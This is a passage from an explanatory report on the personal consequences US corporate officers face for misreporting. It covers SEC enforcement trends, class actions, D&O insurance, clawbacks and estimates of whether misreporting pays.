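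But the share was also about two-thirds in fiscal 2025, so the number of actions charging an individual fell by about 22%, from about 202 (two-thirds of 303) to about 157 (two-thirds of 235). The SEC said that nearly nine in ten of the standalone actions it filed in fiscal 2025 after the change of leadership charged individuals. Two sweeps in fiscal 2026, batches of similar cases against investment advisers over misleading registration forms, may explain part of the decline from that share.

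All these figures include Ponzi schemers and insider traders. For public companies, Randall's report on the Cornerstone figures states that a larger share of actions named individuals in 2026 than in any of the previous 10 years. But the number of actions fell from 56 in fiscal 2025 to 16 in fiscal 2026. Between October 2009 and September 2025, the database recorded 359 individuals in 1,049 actions against public companies and subsidiaries, or about one for every three actions. At that rate, the fiscal 2025 actions would have named about 19 people, and the fiscal 2026 actions would have had to name more than one person each, on average, to match that.

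The accounting cases also suggest a fall. The SEC began cases against 38 people and organisations in 2024 and 11 in 2025. These counts include companies and auditors, so at most 11 officers faced new charges in these cases in 2025.

However, the Cornerstone count of public-company actions leaves out cases that name only officers, which may be becoming more common. In the first half of fiscal 2026, individuals were the only defendants in a record 54% of all SEC actions, according to Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026). Estimates by Huffman and colleagues, also at Brattle, imply about 23 company reporting cases in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. Jones Day found 26 reporting and disclosure cases against companies or executives in all of fiscal 2025. The two counts use different definitions, so they are only weak evidence that misreporting cases of all kinds fell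 much less than the headline drop from 56 to 16.

The number of officers charged over misreporting has therefore probably fallen since 2024, though these data are not enough to give a reliable figure. The SEC could settle the matter by publishing an annual count of the officers of reporting companies it charged over their companies' reports.

### The dispute over what the counts mean

Atkins said in May 2026 that the SEC no longer judges its enforcement programme by the number of actions it brings. A few days later, David Woodcock, the new enforcement director, told a conference that the change was deliberate, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net.

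In its results for fiscal 2025, the SEC argued that its previous leaders had inflated its enforcement figures with cases that did not benefit investors. Its main example was 95 actions since fiscal 2022 against firms whose staff had discussed business on unrecorded channels, such as personal messaging apps. These brought in $2.3 billion in penalties, but the SEC now says they identified no direct harm to investors. It also blamed an "unprecedented rush" to file cases before the presidential inauguration in January 2025 for inflating the fiscal 2025 figures. It said that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results, so a change of priorities in 2025 would not show up immediately.

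The first of these points is partly right. According to the fiscal 2024 edition of Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity*, 38 of that year's 80 actions against public companies and subsidiaries came from sweeps, including 22 over unrecorded messages. Excluding the sweeps leaves 42 actions for fiscal 2024, and excluding the nine messaging cases that the SEC filed in January 2025 leaves 47 for fiscal 2025. The total for 2026 was only 16, so the end of these sweeps explains only a small part of the fall.

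The argument about time is harder to dismiss. If the SEC began more fraud investigations in 2025, many of the resulting cases should arrive in fiscal 2027 and 2028. The agency created a unit for financial reporting and accounting fraud in August 2026, and Huffman and colleagues caution against reading the third-quarter dip in reporting cases as a retreat. But the SEC has lost hundreds of enforcement employees over the past two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new AI office to help staff spot anomalies earlier and review documents faster, which might make up for some of the loss.

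Critics object to the priorities themselves. Gerald Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, argues that the SEC spent decades enforcing rules designed to prevent harm, as well as punishing fraud after it happened, and has now departed from that approach. His article, *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, links the policy to a drastic decline in enforcement.

Hodgkins's objection matters for certification because the officers' statements about controls are also meant to prevent harm. Jones Day expects the SEC to disfavour cases based on weak controls or unintentional errors. In all seven reporting and disclosure cases that Jones Day counted after the change of leadership, the SEC alleged intentional deception. Under such a policy, officers who order the accounts falsified are still at risk, but those who avoid asking questions are at much less risk. The policy also benefits honest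 officers, who need not fear that the SEC will punish them for a mistake in a difficult estimate.

The SEC brought far more cases in the Gensler years, but the high total did not mean that certifying officers were at much risk. Steinberg and Steinberg found hardly any cases over false certificates and almost none against officers of the largest companies. The critics therefore cannot simply point to those years as a model.

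### Archer-Daniels-Midland

One of the few 2026 cases against a very large company, Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), led to different results for each of the three executives involved. ADM, a crop trader and food processor, reports its results in three segments. The Nutrition segment makes flavours, proteins and other ingredients, and ADM had told investors to expect the segment's operating profit to grow by 15% to 20% a year. The segments trade with one another, and ADM stated in its reports that it recorded these sales at roughly market prices.

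In January 2026 the SEC found that this had not been true when Nutrition was about to miss its targets. Executives had arranged rebates and price changes in Nutrition's favour, some of them retroactive, on terms that ADM did not offer to outside customers. Suppose another segment sells Nutrition $50 million of ingredients and later grants it a $5 million rebate. Nutrition's profit rises by $5 million and the other segment's falls by $5 million, so ADM's total profit does not change. The transactions misled investors about where the profit came from, which mattered because ADM had promoted Nutrition as a source of growth. When ADM announced in January 2024 that it was investigating these practices and had put its finance chief on leave, its shares fell 24% in a day.

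ADM paid a $40 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. That was more than a fifth of the $184 million that Randall reports for all the SEC's settlements with public companies and subsidiaries in fiscal 2026. The outcomes for the executives were as follows:

- Vince Macciocchi, who ran Nutrition, settled for about $530,000 and accepted a three-year officer-and-director bar.
- Ray Young, the finance chief until 2022, settled for about $650,000 and received no bar.
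- Vikram Luthar, who succeeded Young and was the finance chief on leave in 2024, did not settle with the others. The SEC sued him in federal court, accusing him of directing some of the adjustments.

Most of the money Macciocchi and Young paid was repayment of gains, with interest. The penalties were only about $125,000 and $75,000, small sums for senior executives of a company of ADM's size. The DOJ closed its own investigation of ADM without bringing charges.

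Young and Luthar had certified ADM's reports as finance chiefs. Macciocchi, who headed a segment, had not, yet he was the only one of the three to accept a bar in January. The SEC evidently gave more weight to what each man had done than to whether he had certified the reports. The statistics can also miss an officer. Cornerstone's definition excludes the lawsuit against Luthar from the 16 actions because the suit names no company.

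### The pardon of Trevor Milton

Even a conviction does not determine how much an executive will lose. Trevor Milton founded Nikola, a company developing electric and hydrogen-powered trucks, and promoted its shares to small investors with false claims about its technology. He made many of them in interviews and on social media, so the case did not depend on a certificate. A federal jury in New York convicted him of securities fraud and wire fraud in October 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in December 2023.

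Milton remained free while he appealed. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned him, before he had served any of his sentence. Prosecutors had recently asked the court to order him to pay investors about $680 million, and the pardon also ended that possibility. A pardon covers only federal crimes, so it does not by itself prevent the SEC or investors from suing.

The possibility of clemency lowers the expected sanction. In the earlier example, an officer with $4 million to gain and $20 million to lose is deterred only if the chance of detection is above 20%. If prison, fines and restitution make up $12 million of that loss, and he sees a one-in-four chance of a pardon that would cancel them, his expected loss if caught falls to $17 million. The chance of detection must then be above about 24% to deter him.

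The effect is probably smaller for most officers, because few are ever convicted and few of those could count on a pardon. Milton and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to Trump's 2024 campaign effort, and Trump said prosecutors had pursued Milton because he was a supporter. If officers believe that money or political connections improve their chances of a pardon, clemency will weaken the threat most for the wealthiest of them.

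## Finding out who pays: class actions, insurance and clawbacks

Investors can sue an officer whom the SEC never charges. In a securities class action, a few investors claim damages on behalf of everyone who traded at a price distorted by a misstatement. Plaintiffs filed 207 of these suits in 2025 and 121 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). The SEC brought only 16 public-company actions in all of fiscal 2026. Class actions usually name the chief executive and the finance chief, and the damages claimed would ruin either of them, but the company and its insurers nearly always pay.

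Few of the new suits concern false accounts. *Section 10(b) and Section 11 Filings and Settlements* (2026), a half-yearly count by the consultancy CRA, found that six of 117 filings in the first half of 2026 involved accounting violations or restated earnings, down from 21 in the first half of 2024. Many of the others accuse a company of misleading investors about a product, a market or a risk.

### From complaint to settlement

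Law firms typically file within weeks of the bad news, sometimes within days. Most sue under Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule, which is available to both investors and the SEC. *Despite Initial Fears To The Contrary* (Vogel and Slavin, 2009) lists what investors must show: a false or misleading statement of a material fact, scienter, a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance on the statement, and a loss that the statement caused. Investors don't usually have to prove that they read the report, because courts presume that they relied on the market price, which the report affected. Without this presumption, thousands of buyers could hardly sue together.

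Scienter, the required state of mind, is the hardest element to establish at the start of a case. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the complaint must state specific facts that support a "strong inference" that the officer acted with scienter. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. President Clinton had vetoed the act, fearing that even investors with the most painful losses would have their cases dismissed at this stage, but Congress overrode him.

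The defendants almost always respond with a motion to dismiss. Until the judge rules on it, the 1995 act generally suspends discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. An email like the controller's warning about the bad-debt estimate could supply the proof, but the investors' lawyers can't demand it yet. They have to build the inference from what outsiders can find, such as a restatement, statements from former employees, or large share sales by executives while the price was too high.

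Most suits that finish are dismissed. CRA found that, of the cases filed in the ten years to June 2026, 47% had been dismissed, 28% had settled and 25% were still active. The cases that settled in the first half of 2026 had taken a median of 3.7 years, long enough for many of the officers involved to have left their jobs.

Securities class actions very rarely go to trial. Juries reached verdicts in three of them in the first half of 2026, and Cornerstone Research had recorded no other year since 2009 with more than one trial. Two of the juries cleared the defendants. The third found Elon Musk personally liable for false or misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter, which he was then buying, so the case did not concern an officer's reporting on his own company.

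### Following the money in a $20 million settlement

The median settlement in the first half of 2026 was $20 million, compared with an inflation-adjusted $13 million for 2017 to 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* (2026). NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) put the median at $18 million, and CRA put it at $12.9 million. The three firms use different samples.

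Suppose a company settles with investors for $20 million after its finance chief overstated a year's profit. He owns 0.1% of the shares and received a $1 million bonus for that year. Under its directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, the company pays the first $5 million of the settlement itself. The court awards the investors' lawyers 25% of the settlement; the usual range is 25% to 30%.

| Who pays or receives | Amount |
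|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $15 million |
| The company pays | $5 million |
| The finance chief pays | Nothing |
| The investors' lawyers receive | $5 million |
| Investors receive | $15 million |

The finance chief's shares lose about $5,000 in value, and the settlement leaves his bonus untouched.

Suppose a pension fund owns 2% of this company and of every other company that buys D&O insurance, and suffered 2% of the investors' losses. It receives $300,000. As a shareholder, it bears $100,000 of the company's payment. The insurers recover their $15 million over time through the premiums they charge all their clients, and the fund bears another $300,000 of that. It has spent $400,000 to receive $300,000, and the $100,000 difference is its share of the lawyers' fee. The company's own defence costs and the insurers' profit would add to its loss.

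An investor who bought at the inflated price, sold after the fall and owns no other shares does better, because other people fund his compensation. But he recovers very little of his loss. In the first half of 2026, the median settlement was 5.4% of "plaintiff-style damages", Cornerstone Research's term for an estimate of investors' potential losses based on the methods their lawyers use. At that rate, a $20 million settlement would cover about $370 million of estimated losses, and investors would receive about 4% of those losses after the lawyers' fee.

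### How often individuals pay

The best data on officers come from Correia and Klausner's *Are Securities Class Actions "Supplemental" to SEC Enforcement?*, which uses court documents and company filings for class actions filed between 2000 and 2011. Of 878 cases that settled with money from the company and its insurer, individual defendants contributed in 43, about 5%.

To check whether most of the officers paid nothing because they had done nothing wrong, Correia and Klausner looked at class actions that ran alongside an SEC case about the same conduct. In 196 of these pairs, the SEC had penalised at least one individual, but only 24 of the matching class actions (12%) led to a payment by an individual. In the other 172, no individual contributed to the investors' settlement, even though at least one had paid the SEC a penalty or accepted a bar from serving at public companies. An SEC sanction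 doesn't prove guilt, because it often follows a settlement without any admission, but the defendants' innocence cannot explain most of these results.

In *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?*, Klausner, Hegland and Goforth (2013) reached the same conclusion from cases filed between 2006 and 2010 and settled by the end of 2012. According to Stanford Law School's summary, insurers contributed to 85% of the settlements studied. Neither sample covers settlements from the past decade, but the incentives that produced those results have not changed much.

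Outside directors, who sit on the board but don't work for the company, are safer still. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, searched for every case in which outside directors of public companies had paid out of their own pockets and found 13 in 25 years. Only eight of these were in securities class actions, out of several thousand filed. Black and colleagues concluded that directors with good insurance face a real risk only in a "perfect storm", in which the company is insolvent, the insurance is too small, the legal claim is unusually strong, and the directors who are most to blame also have money worth pursuing. At WorldCom, which came close to this description, twelve former directors agreed in 2005 to pay about $25 million themselves.

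### How insurance covers officers accused of fraud

An officer normally has two protections, indemnification and directors and officers (D&O) insurance. Indemnification is the company's promise to repay his legal costs and liabilities. State law generally limits it to officers who acted in good faith, and the SEC has long regarded indemnification for some securities law liabilities as contrary to public policy. D&O insurance reimburses the company for what it pays on his behalf, covers the company's own share of a securities settlement, and pays the officer's costs directly if the company is bankrupt or is not allowed to indemnify him.

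The policy excludes deliberate fraud, but under the usual wording the exclusion applies only after a final judgment has established the fraud. A guilty plea or a criminal conviction would normally trigger it too. Until then, the insurer pays the officer's lawyers and contributes to any settlement, which typically contains no admission. An officer who did falsify the accounts can therefore keep his cover by settling before anybody proves it.

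This gives a guilty officer a strong reason to settle, and an innocent one has nearly as strong a reason because a mistaken verdict could bankrupt him. If he is still the chief executive, he also has great influence over whether the company settles. He can tell the board that he did nothing wrong but that paying would avoid legal costs, distraction and the risk of a bad verdict. Correia and Klausner note that a standard term forbids insurers to withhold their consent to a settlement unreasonably.

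The investors' lawyers have little reason to insist that officers pay personally. They receive the same percentage whoever pays, and collecting from an individual is slower than collecting from an insurer. If they proved at trial that the officers had committed fraud, they might also void the insurance policy that was going to pay them. Both sides therefore benefit from leaving open whether the officer lied, which is the question that matters for deterrence.

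### Delaware's waiver for officers

Since 2022, Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, has let companies add a charter clause that protects senior officers from some damages claims. Unlike insurance, this protection, known as exculpation, means the officer owes nothing in the first place. Delaware has allowed similar clauses for directors since 1986, and by 2020 more than 95% of its public companies had one.

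The officers' version has little effect on liability for misreporting. Frankenreiter and Talley explain in *Sticky Charters?* that it waives damages only for breaches of the duty of care, the state-law duty to manage the company with reasonable diligence. It does not cover disloyalty or bad faith. It also does not cover derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, like the one HealthSouth's shareholders won against Richard Scrushy.

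A charter clause authorised by Delaware law cannot waive claims under Rule 10b-5, because the federal Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or its rules. The Delaware clause also mainly excuses carelessness, whereas a Rule 10b-5 claim requires scienter.

Companies have been slow to adopt clauses that protect officers. Frankenreiter and Talley found that fewer than 20% of Delaware's public companies had done so within two years. They suggest that officers may already have enough protection from other sources, or that companies are waiting to see how courts treat the clauses.

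### Money that does come from the officer

SEC penalties are much harder to pass on. An officer who settles with the agency must normally promise not to seek reimbursement of the penalty from his company or an insurer, although either may have paid for his defence. In Correia and Klausner's sample, 205 of 297 SEC cases led to a monetary penalty against an individual, whereas individuals paid personally in about one class action settlement in twenty. But the median penalty was only $75,000 per person, so even a penalty the officer pays himself may be small compared with a bonus.

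Clawbacks recover pay that an officer received based on figures the company later corrected. Two federal schemes apply to executives of listed companies, and neither requires proof that the officer himself did anything wrong.

| | Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Rule 10D-1 and the stock-exchange rules |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2002 | 2023 |
| Who repays | Chief executive and finance chief | All executive officers, including former ones |
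| Trigger | A restatement that results from misconduct by someone | Any required restatement, even after an honest error |
| Amount | All bonuses and share-based pay received in the 12 months after the false report, plus profits from selling the company's shares | Only the excess over what the corrected figures would have earned, for the three previous financial years |
| Who enforces it | The SEC | The company, which can lose its stock-exchange listing if it does not |

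In 2009 the SEC used Section 304 to sue Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, for more than $4 million in bonuses and share profits. Other executives had falsified the company's accounts, but the SEC did not allege that Jenkins had taken part in the fraud or known about it. Jenkins argued that Congress could not have meant to penalise an innocent man. In 2010 a federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss the case, because the section requires misconduct but not necessarily by the officer who must repay. Jenkins settled in 2011 for $2.8 million. The Ninth Circuit adopted the same reading in *SEC v. Jensen* in 2016. Another appeals court had already held that a company may not indemnify its officers against a Section 304 claim.

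The section has nevertheless recovered little from most officers, largely because only the SEC can enforce it. The main exception came in 2007, when William McGuire, the former chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealth, agreed to give up about $448 million in bonuses, profits on shares and unexercised options. The case concerned options that the company had backdated to days when its share price was low.

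Rule 10D-1 removes the SEC's discretion by requiring the company to pursue the money, except in narrow circumstances, such as when recovery would cost more than the sum at stake. Congress ordered the rule in 2010, the SEC adopted it in 2022, and the exchanges required listed companies to have a recovery policy by December 2023. The company may not indemnify the officer or pay for insurance against the loss.

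Each company reports its own recoveries in its annual filings, so anyone who wants a total has to compile it company by company. In most early disclosures, companies appear to have concluded that nobody owed anything, often because the figures they corrected had not been used to set anyone's bonus. The rule covers pay that depends on financial results or the share price, but not salary or shares that an officer receives simply for staying at the company.

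The two schemes would also cost the finance chief with the $1 million bonus very different amounts. Suppose $400,000 of the bonus depended on a profit of $100 million, which the company later restates to $98 million, and he made another $300,000 by selling shares in the year after the false report. He would have to repay $400,000 under Rule 10D-1, but could have to repay $1.3 million under Section 304.

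If he is caught, Rule 10D-1 leaves him with roughly the bonus that honest figures would have earned him. Because the rule adds no punishment, an officer who expected no other consequence would still gain on average from misreporting, since he keeps the $400,000 whenever nobody discovers the misstatement. Section 304 is a penalty because it also takes pay he would have earned anyway.

A no-fault clawback gives an honest chief executive a financial reason to question the accounts before she signs, even if she would have a good defence to a fraud claim. A drawback is that the officers who would lose money in a restatement also help decide whether the company needs one. Auditors and the board's audit committee can overrule them, but only if they know about the error.

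### Whether class actions deter officers who don't pay

Defenders of class actions can point to consequences other than damages. If a case survives the motion to dismiss, the investors' lawyers get access to internal documents, and what they find can embarrass the officers or help the SEC. Officers can also lose their jobs because of the publicity. Correia and Klausner found that chief executives, finance chiefs and other officers were more likely to leave after a class action, though less so than after an SEC case. They also found that those who left were less likely to find a comparable job at another public company. The study compared these officers with others whose companies had restated their accounts without being sued, but it is still difficult to separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of the scandal behind it.

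The suits also reach misreporting that the SEC does not pursue. Of 1,738 restatements announced between 2000 and 2011, 308 led to a class action but no SEC case, 25 to an SEC case but no class action, and 207 to both. These counts are the strongest evidence for the Supreme Court's view that private suits supplement the SEC's work, though more than two-thirds of the restatements led to neither kind of case.

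Critics reply that lawyers choose targets for the money. Correia and Klausner found some support for this. They estimated how likely the SEC would have been to pursue each company, then examined the class actions where the SEC had brought no case of its own. Between 56% and 63% of these suits against small companies fell in the fifth of cases that most resembled the SEC's usual targets, compared with about 35% of those against large companies. A finance chief at a large company may therefore face a suit after a sharp fall in the share price whether or not he lied, which weakens his incentive to be honest.

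The merits still affect how much a company pays. *The Role of Directors' and Officers' Insurance* (2015), a study of US insurance policies and fraud settlements, found that estimated damages and the apparent strength of the case explained settlement amounts better than the insurance did. Policy limits were related to the amount only in the weakest cases. So a company with worse accounting can expect to pay more, and its directors have some reason to prevent misreporting. A larger settlement affects the officer who decides what to report mainly through his job and reputation. Studies that compare companies before and after changes in the risk of being sued can test whether that changes behaviour.

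### Arbitration clauses since 2025

A company could avoid class actions if its charter or bylaws required shareholders to take claims to private arbitration individually. For decades the SEC discouraged this by signalling that it might hold up a share offering by any company with such a clause. It reversed that position on 17 September 2025. *SEC Changes Course on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (Shah, French and Adams, 2025) quotes Paul Atkins as explaining that the agency had concluded that the clauses are not inconsistent with federal securities law. The vote was 3–1, and the policy also applies to listed companies that later amend their bylaws or charters, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's New Policy Statement Regarding Effectiveness of Registration Statements*.

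Few companies have adopted mandatory arbitration clauses. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reported that one company, incorporated in Texas, had done so by May 2026. SpaceX, also a Texas corporation, included a clause when it went public. More than 330 companies listed their shares in the year after the policy change, and only SpaceX did so with such a clause, according to *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*, an opinion piece in Chief Investment Officer by Natalia Renta, a critic of the policy.

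Renta infers from the low number that companies consider the clauses bad for business, but legal doubt may explain as much of it. Simpson Thacher (2025), a law firm, noted that Delaware had recently amended its law to require that forum clauses in charters and bylaws provide for a Delaware court, and that the position in Texas and Nevada was unclear. The article on the Harvard forum argues that Delaware law does permit arbitration of federal securities claims. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, law professors at New York University, consider clauses that bind shareholders directly invalid or of uncertain validity under current state law. But they expect some states to change their laws to attract companies, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware's Newest Dilemma* (2026).

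SpaceX's bylaws go further than an ordinary arbitration clause. Their ban on class actions appears to apply even if a dispute ends up in court, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). If shareholders file more than three similar claims within three years, all but the first must wait. The result of the first serves as a nonbinding benchmark for the others, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains. The company therefore cannot pay for one settlement that releases it from all the claims, as it could in a class action.

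A small investor who lost $3,000 would spend more on an individual claim than it could recover, though a pension fund that lost $7 million might still bring one. The company's officers would probably face less publicity, because arbitration is usually private, and publicity is one of the few consequences of a class action that insurance doesn't cover. Arbitration clauses don't limit the SEC or the DOJ, so at companies that adopt them, the threat to officers would depend more on those two agencies. The courts have not yet ruled on whether SpaceX may enforce its clause.

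## Calculating whether misreporting pays

Because companies and their insurers pay for nearly every class action settlement, the main penalties for an officer caught misreporting are the loss of his job, a fall in the value of his shares and, much more rarely, prison. An officer can expect to gain from misreporting when G > p × L, where G is the gain, p the probability of detection and L the loss if caught. Researchers can add up the gains and losses in detected cases, but they have to infer p because nobody can count undetected frauds.

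### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen exposed

Dyck and colleagues estimate that one corporate fraud in three comes to light. They based this estimate on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron and about a fifth of large US public companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for inherited problems. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched the same companies for further scandals. Nobody had expected this scrutiny, so it could not have influenced which companies had already begun to misreport.

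The estimate needs two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been as likely to misreport as other companies, and that the scrutiny exposed all of their frauds. The normal detection probability is then

**p = share of other companies exposed ÷ share of former Andersen clients exposed**

The study covers companies with more than $750 million in assets, and counts problems that began before December 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. Its totals imply, for example, that 51 of 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to restate, compared with about 117 of 2,404 other companies (4.9%). Dividing the second percentage by the first gives 34%.

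The same method gave 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 47% for investors' fraud suits and 52% for SEC accounting cases. Dyck and colleagues base their best estimate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%) on restatements and auditor-exposed frauds, because a new auditor would be much more likely to notice false accounts than, say, a price-fixing scheme.

The first assumption holds up fairly well. On eight measures of fraud, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies between 1998 and 2000. The second is almost certainly too optimistic, because even determined auditors miss some fraud. Any fraud they missed would make the true detection probability lower, so 33% is best read as an upper bound. The estimate also covers only the 25 months after the scandal.

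Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, objects that the study counts honest mistakes and accounting disagreements as fraud (Fortune, 2023). Dyck and colleagues accept that they cannot establish intent, because these cases settle before anyone proves it. The objection weakens their estimate that 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in an average year more than it weakens their estimate of the detection probability, because honest mistakes would raise the counts for both groups of companies. But if honest mistakes are easier to find than deliberate, concealed misreporting, an executive who lies has a less than 33% chance of being detected.

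### Why other estimates are lower

Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, modelled a chief executive who can raise the share price by misstating earnings, and fitted the model to data on restatements. She estimated a 13.91% probability of detection over five years, or about 3% a year. Celentano, Choi and Coyle (2026), in *Consequences of Misreporting*, modelled companies that overstate profits to raise money more cheaply. Using US data from 2003 to 2019, they estimated a detection probability of 2.1% a year, or about 10% over five years.

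In the data that Celentano and colleagues used, companies were caught in an intentional misstatement in 0.8% of company-years. This figure is the share of companies that misreport multiplied by the yearly chance of catching one that does. The model implies that about 38% misreport and 2.1% of those are caught each year, but the figure would also be 0.8% if only 4% misreported and 20% of those were caught. Celentano and colleagues choose between such combinations by fitting the model to other facts, such as how long misreporting lasts, and by assuming that companies misreport whenever doing so pays.

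That assumption is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether officers actually calculate this way. If many of them stay honest even when lying would pay, fewer companies misreport than the model implies, and those that do must be easier to catch than it implies.

The studies also cover different kinds of misreporting. Zakolyukina's model includes all intentional breaches of accounting rules, and small breaches are easier to hide than the frauds that end in lawsuits. Minor manipulation seems to be common. In a survey described by Gies Business (2025), about 27% of executives who were asked directly said their company had manipulated earnings, short of fraud, in the previous five years. The 33% figure is therefore probably a better guide for an officer considering a fraud large enough to ruin him, and the figure of 3% a year for one who wants to lower a bad-debt estimate by $2 million.

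Misconduct detected inside a company often has no public consequence. Eugene Soltes, a Harvard accounting professor, examined confidential records from several large multinationals and found, on average, more than two substantiated cases of financial misconduct per company per week. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* quotes his estimate that a company has a 1.1% chance each year of an SEC accounting case and a 0.5% chance of a DOJ criminal sanction. Many of the internal cases were presumably far less serious than false accounts, but an officer whose colleagues discover his misreporting may still never face a regulator.

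### What happens to officers who are caught

Officers whom the authorities pursue lose a great deal. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the DOJ identified as responsible for misreporting in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and September 2006. By the end of enforcement, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of those were explicitly fired. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges and penalties, including jail sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

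A chief executive who merely presided over misreporting is much less likely to be fired than one held responsible for it. A study led by Aaron Hill of the University of Florida compared more than 300 financial scandals with 59 cases of personal misconduct, such as affairs with subordinates. Chief executives were five times more likely to be fired for personal misconduct than for overseeing financial fraud, according to ExpertFile's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal* (2026). Hill's explanation is that a chief executive can blame somebody else for the accounts. His finding is compatible with that of Karpoff and colleagues, because they counted only people whom the authorities had already held responsible.

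Officers also lose money on their shares. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a companion study by the same three economists, found that for every dollar false accounts had added to a company's market value, the company lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the misreporting was discovered. An officer who keeps his shares therefore usually ends up poorer than if he had told the truth.

### Adding up one finance chief's gains and losses

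To find out whether misreporting pays, researchers must also measure the gains. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, a draft that they revised and published two years later, did this for 499 officers in cases from 2003 to 2015. The sample has three parts:

- 37 officers whom the SEC accused of fraud;
- 253 defendants in 100 class actions;
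- 209 chief executives and finance chiefs of 100 companies that restated their accounts but faced neither an SEC case nor a class action.

For the class actions and restatements, Amiram and colleagues chose the cases with the largest falls in the share price.

One of the 37 was Arthur Knapp, the finance chief of OCZ Technology, which made computer storage drives. The SEC accused him of causing the company to inflate its revenue and profits from 2010 to 2012. The draft's appendix gives the following values for his gains and losses.

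| Item | Effect on his wealth |
|---|---|
| Bonuses | +$100,000 |
| Profit from selling shares and options | +$773,000 |
| Rise in the value of the shares he kept, to their peak | +$3,770,000 |
| Fall in the value of those shares, from the peak | −$7,090,000 |
| Pay lost because OCZ dismissed him | −$1,187,000 |
| Pay from a later part-time job | +$212,000 |
| Repayment and penalty ordered by the SEC | −$130,000 |
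| **Total** | **−$3,552,000** |

A footnote elsewhere in the draft gives different figures for his trading profit and lost pay and omits the later job. The items in that footnote do not add up to the stated total, but those in the appendix do.

Knapp gained about $4.6 million and lost about $8.2 million. If he had known these figures in advance and cared only about money, he would have misreported whenever the chance of detection was below about 57%. The SEC's order accounted for less than 2% of what he lost, and nearly all the rest came from the market and his employer.

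Across the whole sample, officers gained an average of $10.1 million and lost an average of $26.7 million. The medians were much smaller, at $0.9 million gained and $4.4 million lost. Only 39% lost their jobs, compared with 93% in the study by Karpoff and colleagues, because most of the 499 never faced an SEC case.

Some officers gained on balance even though the misreporting was discovered. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2020) put their share at 25.9% in the draft and 32.9% in the published version, which extends to 2016. The dollar averages may also have changed, so any calculation based on the draft's figures is approximate.

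### The break-even point

Dividing the average gain of $10.1 million by the average loss of $26.7 million gives a break-even detection probability of about 38%. If the probability is lower, an officer facing average gains and losses can expect to profit from misreporting.

| Detection probability | Expected sanction | Average profit from misreporting | Extra loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
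| 33% (Dyck and colleagues, about two years) | $8.8 million | $1.3 million | $3.9 million |
| 25% (assumed in the 2018 draft, no stated period) | $6.7 million | $3.4 million | $13.7 million |
| 14% (Zakolyukina, five years) | $3.7 million | $6.4 million | $45.4 million |

Misreporting pays at all three probabilities, but only narrowly at 33%. The confidence interval around that figure extends to 45%, which is above the break-even point. However, 33% is an upper-bound estimate, so the true probability is more likely to be below it.

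The 14% row probably exaggerates the profit because it combines a detection probability for misstatements of all sizes with gains from some of the most damaging cases on record. Zakolyukina's own estimate of the loss is much smaller. The average misstatement costs the chief executive 8.53% of his retirement wealth if detected. A chief executive who expects to retire with $20 million would lose $1.7 million if caught, so the expected sanction over five years is about $240,000, which a single extra bonus could exceed.

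The break-even point also depends on who, if anyone, brings a case. Among officers the SEC accused, the average gain was $5.3 million and the average loss $20 million, so misreporting paid only if the chance of detection was below 27%. The threshold was 35% for class action defendants and 51% for officers whose companies restated without either kind of case. The samples differ in other ways, but they suggest that an SEC case makes misreporting much less attractive, even though the SEC's penalties are a small part of the loss. Officers in the SEC sample lost more from being dismissed than from the fall in the value of their shares.

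### How much an officer must fear prison

The figures leave out prison and disgrace. At a detection probability of 25%, these would have to be as bad as losing another $13.7 million, for the average officer who is caught, for misreporting not to pay. Most caught officers never go to prison, so unless disgrace accounts for most of that average, the harm to the few who are imprisoned must.

If 28% of caught officers serve the average sentence of 4.3 years, the threat of prison alone would deter an officer only if avoiding that sentence were worth at least about $49 million to him, or $11 million for each year in prison. A rich executive might well pay that much to stay out of prison, but one who earns $700,000 a year could not.

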